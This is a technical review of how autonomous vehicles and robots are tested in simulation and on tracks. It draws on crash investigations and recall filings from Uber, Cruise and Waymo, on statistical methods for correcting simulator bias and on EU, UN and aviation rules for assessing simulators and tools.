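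A world model's predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with the real ones and still be wrong. If it predicted 60%, 70% and 80% for policies that really succeed 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, every prediction would be 30 points too high. Overestimates are common. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the world model than in physical trials, even though the researchers drew the 20 starting positions for each task from the model's training distribution. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports the same bias for two world models, based on only five physical trials per task and policy.

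*DreamTrue* (2026) gives a likely reason. Earlier world models sometimes generated images of a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object, possibly because their training data consisted mostly of successful demonstrations. This error is especially serious in a safety test because it hides the failure that the engineer is looking for. DreamTrue's model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

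The bias can also go the other way. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a standard video model used as a baseline underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, while PrimeSim stayed within 7 points for all eight policies. Both this study and *DreamTrue* used a conventional physics simulator as the reference, so their figures don't include the difference between that simulator and reality.

Even PrimeSim's average error of 3 percentage points is small only for policies that fail often. The policies in that study failed in 15% to 71% of trials. If a car fails once in 10,000 encounters, an error of 3 points is 300 times its failure probability. World models are already useful for choosing between robot policies, but these results do not support using them to estimate rare failures.

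### Correcting a simulated estimate with physical runs

Engineers can correct a biased simulator without knowing why it is biased, provided they run some of the same tests physically. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimated success rate = average simulated result over all tests + average of (physical result − simulated result) over the paired tests

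Suppose a car passes 900 of 1,000 simulated tests. Engineers choose 50 of the 1,000 at random and repeat them on a track. The car passed 47 of these 50 in simulation but 42 on the track, so the correction is (42 − 47)/50 = −10 percentage points. The estimated track pass rate for all 1,000 tests is therefore 90% − 10% = 80%.

The track results alone would give a pass rate of 42/50 = 84%. That is probably too high, because the 50 tests happened to be easier than average, with 94% passing in simulation compared with 90% overall. The correction adjusts for this.

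The gain in precision depends on how often the simulation and track verdicts agree on individual tests. If five tests failed only on the track and the other 45 had matching verdicts, the standard error is about 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the track results alone. Reaching 4.3 points without simulation would take about 72 track runs instead of 50. If eight tests failed only on the track and three only in simulation, the failure totals would be unchanged but the standard error would be about 6.5 points, so the engineers would get a more precise estimate from the track results alone.

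Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm. They tested 60 objects both physically and in simulation, with five physical trials per object for the first policy, and tested up to 700 more objects in simulation only. Simulated and physical scores correlated at 0.72, and the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that interval with physical trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort by their measure. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was still over 20%. When they restricted that policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation brought no benefit.

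*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

The method requires drawing the physical tests at random from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The GoMentum results can't be used this way, because the researchers chose their seven cases for being dangerous, marginal or safe. Badithela and colleagues did not fully meet the requirement either. They took their extra simulated objects from a different collection, filtered to resemble the physical one, so their guarantee depends on how close the resemblance is.

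This method still cannot reliably estimate how often rare failures occur. If 50 paired tests all have matching verdicts, the correction is zero, but the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 6% of tests, at 95% confidence. Only more physical runs would reduce that figure, even if a million simulations were added.

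## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Vehicles in service cover far more miles than any test track allows, and accident investigations and recall filings record some of their failures. Engineers can ask what they would have needed to find each failure beforehand: another scenario, a better requirement, a more realistic simulator, a better monitor or fallback, or a different organisation. The records are a biased sample because they omit faults that engineers found in simulation and repaired before release, so they can't show how many failures the tools have prevented.

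### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but the software kept changing its classification of her and could not predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

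Streetsblog LA (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour when it first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, and hit her at 39. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop in 31 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have reduced the collision speed to roughly 22 miles per hour.

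The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was watching a video. According to findings listed by METRO Magazine, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the company had recently cut operators per car from two to one. The NTSB also named inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

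A scenario program in which pedestrians cross anywhere would have covered this situation, but the simulation would also have had to include the perception software. The changing classifications would not have appeared if engineers had given the planner the pedestrian's true position and type, as the Autoware tests did with other road users' positions. Simulating the car without its operator would also have shown how much depended on that person.

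Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). It also introduced a safety management system. Its testing unit had previously lacked a separate safety division and a formal safety plan, so even a good falsification tool might have produced results that nobody was responsible for acting on.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

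On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived.

When a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, its software mistook the impact for a side collision, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The car is supposed to leave the traffic lane after many collisions but stay where it is after others. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the same analysis, concerning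 the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. Presumably the tracking was accurate before the impact and failed afterwards.

The car's fallback, pulling over, caused further harm. A typical falsification set-up would have missed this. If the requirement is that the car must always keep its distance from pedestrians, robustness reaches its lowest value at the impact, and dragging the person afterwards doesn't lower it further. Many simulations also end at the first collision. Engineers would have needed scenarios with a person lying close to the car and a separate requirement, for instance that the car must not move after hitting a person until someone has checked that it is safe.

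Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, random driving would have to cover 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October.

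Cruise's communication with regulators also failed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging to regulators without pointing the dragging out, and that transmission problems had kept some officials from seeing the video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* adds that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

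### Gates, chains and school buses

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its system detected the barrier or to how it responded. Detection and response need different tests. Barrier types are easy to add to a scenario program, but a chain fills very few pixels and returns few laser points, so a simulator that draws it too clearly would miss a detection failure.

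Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The main update reached the whole fleet that December, more than four months before the recall. A recall date therefore doesn't show when the developer found or repaired a fault.

The cause of Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is more clearly documented. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a new software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo lists 12 related citations and no collisions. The fix, which reached all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November,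 prioritizes waiting for the bus over getting out of its way.

A rulebook that ranks requirements could have helped by making the conflict between the two rules explicit. Testing the complete system after the change in prediction could also have helped, because the older feature was safe only as long as the predictions behaved as before. In those tests, the bus would have to stand still long enough for the car to classify it as an obstruction.

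The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation would have found this failure only if it included wrong answers from the remote assistant.

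In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The most important case of 2026 also involves a failed repair. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

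Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software of 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Its next recall filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and was still working on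 a remedy when it announced the recall. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

A search after the June update could have varied the spacing of the cones, the position of the signs, the light and the other hazards that might draw a car into the closed lane. Replaying the recorded incidents would have shown only that the update handled those incidents. Cars with the same software respond to the same closure in the same way, so a cluster of seven entries in one day is statistically closer to one observation than to seven independent ones.

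A second recall, filed the same day, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In May, a car stopped at an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then moved off and crashed. The system lacked a requirement that a stop signal remain in force until someone cancels it. Scenic 3 traces lines of sight, so a test could vary when and for how long another vehicle hides the officer.

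On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on. The interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was to narrow the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Such restrictions can take effect the same day, as these did, but they rely on forecasting where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

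### Where the gaps lay

The last column is an interpretation, because the investigators and companies do not sort failures by stage of a toolchain.

| Case | What failed | Remedy | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Classification and path prediction; no automatic emergency braking | New software, safety management system | Scenario, fallback, organisation |
| Cruise, 2023 | Classification of the collision | Updated collision detection | Requirement after an impact, scenario |
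| Waymo, gates and chains | Detection or response | Software update | Scenario, possibly simulator |
| Waymo, school buses | Prediction and priorities; later, a remote assistant | Software update | Requirement, retesting after a change, human fallback |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Recognition and priorities | Software update, then no freeway driving | Scenario, requirement, testing of the fix |
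| Waymo, flooded roads | Response to detected water | Narrower operating conditions | Requirement |

In four of the six cases, the car had detected the hazard before it did the wrong thing. Uber's car had detected Herzberg, Cruise's had tracked the pedestrian, and Waymo's had stopped for buses and slowed for water. Better object detection would not have been enough, which supports VerifAI's approach of testing the whole closed loop. The requirements also become more important, because a falsifier would have reported the Cruise car's second manoeuvre as a failure only if someone had thought to forbid it.

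The table contains four Waymo cases partly because Waymo's cars drive so many miles. The school-bus violations are also unusually easy to document, since the bus in the Austin incident carried cameras that film passing vehicles. A car that misjudges an ordinary gap in traffic without hitting anything may leave no public record.

### From an accident back to a test

Engineers can turn an accident into a set of related tests. Dreossi and colleagues did this with a collision in Tempe in March 2017, a year before Herzberg's death. A human driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through an intersection.

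Their Scenic program places the two cars at random points along their lanes. It blocks their view with two stopped cars in the lane between them, the first up to half a metre to either side of the centre and the second 5 to 8 metres behind the first. The turning car follows a path computed from map data. The self-driving car either keeps its speed or brakes hard when a simulated "smart intersection" warns it about the turning car. By varying the starting positions, the researchers could determine how early the warning must come to reliably avoid a crash.

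They give no figure, but a simple calculation shows what such a test measures. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds, so the warning must come at least 1.25 seconds before the car would reach the other car's path. Poor grip or a delay in the warning increases the time needed.

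Simulating variations of an accident is more informative than replaying it once, but the result depends on what the engineer varies. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a tall vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and Waymo said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, according to a peer-reviewed model (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*).

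That comparison is useful evidence about reaction and braking, but it holds the initial speed fixed. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at just under 16 miles per hour would have stopped in time. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might already have slowed down, so a reconstruction should vary the initial speed too.

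### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Recall records list failures but don't show how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance, a comparison that fleet statistics can help with. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week that autumn. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that a peer-reviewed study by Waymo found a significantly lower crash rate than for human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says its vehicles have one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers.

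The company has an interest in these results, but an outside analysis also points to improvement. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used federal data to show that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

The precision of a ratio such as one twelfth depends on the number of crashes it is based on. Suppose the fleet had 5 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. The exact 95% interval for a count of 5 runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the human rate would be between about 5 and 37 times as high as the fleet's. That would be convincing evidence of a large difference, but its size would remain uncertain. The human baseline must also come from similar streets and use the same definition of a crash.

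Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August 2026. If the fleet kept driving 2 million miles a week, it had covered about 210 million miles by then, which gives 1.4 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.2. The national rate for 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet could be almost four times safer than that or almost four times more dangerous. The three collisions are also weak evidence of how Waymo's cars drive, because human drivers hit two of the cars from behind and, in the third case, a human driver reportedly threw a pedestrian into the side of one.

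An average crash rate can also hide a bad software release. The faulty school-bus behaviour lasted about nine weeks after the release was widely deployed. In that time the fleet drove some 18 million miles, about 14% of its total by then. If the release had doubled the crash rate over those miles, the overall average would have risen by only about 14%. The violations caused no collisions, so they did not affect the crash rate.

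Years of driving on city streets also cannot show how the cars will perform on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides only in 2025. A crash-rate comparison would not have included the closed-lane incidents that led to California's ban, because none of them involved a crash.

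## What developers report and what regulators ask for

Recall filings describe a fault and its repair, but rarely the tests run before release. Surveys, interviews and public code give some idea of how engineers test and why they don't use some tools.

### Why robot developers avoided simulation in 2019

Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robot developers in November 2019 for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020). About 85% had used simulation for testing, and roughly 60% of those had tried to automate it. Yet 28 of the 82 had decided against simulation for at least one project. Fifteen gave lack of time or resources as a reason, 15 said simulation was not realistic enough, six lacked the expertise, and four had no simulator for their robot.

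One developer's model left out the tyres, so the simulated vehicle cornered unrealistically at higher speeds. Another found setting up the physical robot easier and more accurate than simulating it. Automated testing was difficult because many simulators would not run from a script without a display, gave different results for the same starting conditions, or had unstable programming interfaces. These problems are serious for falsification, because the search has to start and reset the simulator and score the results hundreds of times unattended.

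Afzal and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through robotics forums and mailing lists. Every respondent had used a simulator, so the survey doesn't show how many developers never try one.

Testing in public robotics projects is still informal. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) examined 141 repositories of robot-control software and found evidence of testing in 90, mostly in simulation. Developers appeared to judge the results by eye. One repository included three test courses but no pass criteria, so a falsifier would have nothing to minimise until someone wrote a requirement. Companies may test more carefully in private. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of research on robot testing, attributes ad hoc testing partly to missing standards and the variety of robot software platforms.

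### Six months with a search tool at ANYbotics

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapts Surrealist, a search tool originally written for drones, to test how a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics avoids obstacles at industrial sites. An engineer supplies a starting scene, and Surrealist moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to reduce the robot's smallest distance to them, which serves as the robustness measure in this form of falsification.

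The integration took three months, with one researcher spending about 80% of their time on it. The two research tools needed only about 600 lines of new code, so most of the work presumably went into connecting them to the company's software.

In a pilot, the search generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation algorithm, which reached its goal in 40.3% of them. A newer algorithm reached it in 71.2% of the same tests. That comparison is biased towards the newer algorithm, because the tests were generated to expose the older one's weaknesses. But the newer algorithm still succeeded in 68.3% of 422 tests generated against it, so most of the difference is probably real. These percentages don't estimate how often the robot would fail at a customer's site.

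ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on five versions of its own software. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and six saw at least some potential for using its reports as formal evidence. Only three had used the tool themselves, and all of them first watched a 14-minute video about the project.

Surrealist had already produced every failure that one engineer had seen. But field tests of the released software revealed two new types of failure, and the team then asked for simulated tests that targeted them. Another engineer wanted a further round of physical tests before release, to cover unforeseen interactions and the limits of the onboard computer.

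### How companies test automated vehicles

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 survey responses from people who test automated driving, 59% of them at research institutes. The survey drew 206 replies from 5,200 emails, and many were incomplete, so the sample may not represent the field well. CARLA was the most popular simulator. Of those who tested complete driving systems, about 90% treated the system as a black box and 72% used expert knowledge to design scenarios. For tests of single modules, search-based methods, which include falsification, were more common in research institutes than in companies.

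Liao and colleagues also report that 52.73% of industry practitioners focus on real-world testing, while 62.30% of academics use simulators. But the sample had 59 respondents from research institutes and 41 others, and neither percentage gives a whole number of people in those groups. The percentages would fit if 29 of 55 road testers worked in industry and 38 of 61 simulator users were academics. Industry would still rely more on road testing and academia more on simulation.

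Interviews show more clearly how companies decide when to stop testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people at nine companies in six countries, seven of them recruited through existing contacts. Eight described testing in stages, from models and software to hardware and then the complete vehicle. They did not consider any simulator realistic in general. One good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera network.

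No company had a single rule for when testing was sufficient. The interviewees mentioned requirements fixed in advance, scenario coverage, mileage targets for successive releases, and comparison with human drivers. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources limited how much they tested.

Song and colleagues identified 13 problems. Engineers have at least partial remedies for some of them, such as adding recorded traffic to a scenario collection. One interviewee noted that a trained network can behave differently after engineers convert it for the car's computer, so the team has to test it again in simulation. But nobody reported a generally effective solution for failures that don't recur, for safety arguments about learned components, or for deciding what is "safe enough". An interviewee who already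 used structured assurance cases said these cases left the last question open.

The interviewees did not describe formal proof among their practices, and one warned that optimisation can produce unrealistic scenarios. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) notes that some standards permit, recommend or require formal methods, but that regulators may expect something different from what a proof delivers. A company that pays for a proof could therefore still have to run the same physical tests.

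### When a learned controller replaces a conventional one

Two studies of Simulink models examine how a learned controller affects the tools. The first, by Yusuf and Gaaloul, found more blocks and connections in six of eight systems. It reports average increases of 25.7% in relevant blocks and 20.5% in their connections, but the averages in its table imply increases of only 21% and 14%.

They also ran S-TaLiRo on three of the systems, with eight requirements and 30 searches of at most 300 iterations each. It found violations in an average of 26.25 of the 30 searches for the conventional versions and 18.25 for the learned ones. For the steam condenser, finding a violation took 0.2 seconds with the conventional controller and 59 to 86 seconds with the learned ones, depending on the training algorithm. The paper's text gives the number of requirements violated as seven for the conventional versions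 and five for the learned ones, but a table gives eight and six.

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that falsification is less effective on learned controllers. The results don't establish this, because controllers that violate their requirements less often would produce the same results. Running a second falsifier or a large random sample on the same models would help separate the two explanations. The times are also hard to interpret, since a simulation that includes a neural network may run more slowly.

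A second, larger study, Yusuf and Gaaloul's *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (2026), compared 31 conventional with 31 AI-enabled controllers and asked 13 practitioners to assess 12 of them. Constraint blocks, such as one that caps commands at a permitted maximum, appeared in ten of the conventional controllers but only four of the AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul warn that developers of learned controllers now handle limits during training, where a reviewer of the diagram can't see them. A training penalty also only discourages excessive commands, so the controller can still issue one that a constraint block would have prevented.

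The warning is sensible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Twenty-three of the 31 AI-enabled controllers use the same reinforcement-learning template, which contains no constraint blocks. Four of the other eight have a constraint block, a higher share than among conventional controllers. None of the six model predictive controllers has one, but controllers of that type normally enforce limits inside their optimisation, so a missing block doesn't prove that a limit is missing.

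The practitioners rated constraint blocks as slightly more essential in AI-enabled controllers than in conventional ones, perhaps because they mistook other blocks for constraint blocks. Engineers can avoid this confusion by placing a constraint block after the network. The block's limit then holds whatever the network outputs, and a reviewer or a verifier can check it.

A falsifier treats the model as a black box, so it works the same way whatever the diagram contains, but a reachability tool needs the network and everything around it in a form it can analyse. Subsystems and their ports made up about 70% of the blocks in both groups, so most of the diagram lies outside the control law. User-written code, which is harder to translate into that form, appeared in 29 of the AI-enabled controllers and 14 of the conventional ones, though the shared template again accounts for most of the difference.

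### How the EU assesses a simulator

Regulators don't certify one simulator for every use. They ask the manufacturer to show that its simulator is good enough for the claim it supports. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, calls this a credibility assessment. For the braking car, it would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the toolchain. The manufacturer states what each model is for, what it assumes, where it stops being valid, and how serious a wrong result would be.
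2. Show that competent people manage it. This covers the team's experience and the control of software versions.
3. Trace the data. If the tyre model comes from tests on dry asphalt, the documentation has to make that clear.
4. Verify the software. The manufacturer looks for programming faults, estimates numerical errors, and finds out which inputs affect the result most.
5. Validate against physical tests. It chooses quantities to compare, such as stopping distance, sets the accuracy needed, and shows that the simulator achieves it across the conditions it will be used for.
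6. Characterise the remaining uncertainty. If simulated stopping distances can be 1 metre too short, the manufacturer needs at least that much extra margin before it accepts a simulated pass.

The paired runs at GoMentum are the kind of evidence that step 5 requires.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compares these EU rules with four other frameworks, including a NASA standard. The team, which includes engineers from Renault and Stellantis, calls the rules a useful baseline but "general and qualitative". It also finds that the frameworks rely largely on what developers declare about their own models. This is a particular problem when a supplier delivers a compiled model to protect its know-how, because the car maker can run it but not inspect it.

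Barbedienne and colleagues mainly object that all five frameworks assess single models, while a vehicle simulator combines many. Suppose the camera, tyre and brake models can each add a 1-metre error to the car's final distance from the obstacle. Each model passes its own checks, and the simulated car stops 7 metres away, above the 5-metre minimum. If the errors add up, the real car could stop only 4 metres away.

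Sensitivity analysis helps identify the models that most affect a simulation's results. The Morris method starts from a random setting of all parameters, changes one at a time by a fixed step, and records how much the result changes. It repeats this from other random settings. With 20 parameters and 10 starting points, it takes 10 × 21 = 210 simulations. If tyre grip has the largest average effect on stopping distance, engineers can focus their track tests on it. However, the method ranks parameters rather than whole models, and Barbedienne and colleagues found little research on measuring the influence of a complete model inside a larger simulator.

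### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as UN Regulation 185, sets conditions for type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

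Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and test the vehicle virtually, on tracks and on roads. They must also present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they must keep monitoring the vehicle and report safety problems. According to UN News (2026), test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. Draft guidance explains how to assess simulators but adds no obligations.

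*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, says the regulation relies on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance metrics. The motoring federation FIA supports the new rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not final proof that the technology is safe.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text, still called a draft, to the treaty's members on 30 July. Members normally have six months to object, so the regulation could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

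### Aviation and the qualification of tools

Aviation rules also cover whether engineers can trust the tool that does the checking. Under the software standard DO-178C and its companion DO-330, how strictly a tool must be qualified depends on what an error in it could do. A code generator needs the strictest qualification because it can put a fault into the aircraft. The requirements are lighter for a verification tool, which can only miss a fault, but they become stricter if engineers use its result to skip other checks. To qualify a tool, engineers treat it as a product with its own requirements, tests and version records. Under the car industry's ISO 26262, they similarly assess whether a tool error could matter and whether anyone would notice it.

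Under this logic, engineers don't need much trust in a falsifier to accept a counterexample, because they can replay it. Their trust in the tool matters when it finds no counterexample and they want to count that as evidence. The same applies to neural network verifiers, which still give some wrong answers in competitions. If a verifier also outputs a proof that a small program can check, engineers could qualify that program instead of the verifier.

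The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance, an approach for learned components. Developers define the conditions in which the component must work, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check that the trained model keeps its verified properties on the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its AI guidance into formal specifications. SAE's ARP6983, a joint project with the European standards body EUROCAE, addresses the development process for learned components. Both efforts are relevant to the problem that a proof can hold for a network at full precision but not for the deployed program.

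### Where the tools and the demands meet

| What authorities ask | What current tools can supply | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the operating conditions | Scenario programs and coverage figures | Whether important conditions are missing |
| The simulator is credible | Sensitivity analysis and comparisons with track runs | How large an error is acceptable |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Bounds on the failure probability | The acceptable risk, and whether the simulated conditions match real ones |
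| The learned component stays within its limits | Runtime monitors and some proofs | How many missed alarms to tolerate |
| The evidence forms one argument | Contracts that combine tests and proofs, so far for small systems | Whether the assumptions are true |

The toolkits are most useful for calculating results and least useful for deciding what threshold those results must meet. Song and colleagues' interviewees want clearer acceptance criteria, but regulators mostly leave it to manufacturers to propose the criteria, then judge the manufacturers' argument for them.

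The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, or about seven years for a fleet driving 2 million miles a week. No developer can supply this evidence before release, so a numerical limit is not enough by itself, and regulators have good reason to accept simulation, audits and safety cases as well. Approval therefore depends heavily on whether the simulator is credible, but Barbedienne and colleagues found that the frameworks offer only limited means of independently checking developers' claims about its credibility.

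Developers and regulators may also disagree about what a search for failures proves. Most of the ANYbotics engineers could imagine submitting Surrealist's reports as formal evidence. The reports would show convincingly which failures the team found and repaired, but an authority that wants a failure rate would need a separate random sample from a distribution it accepts.
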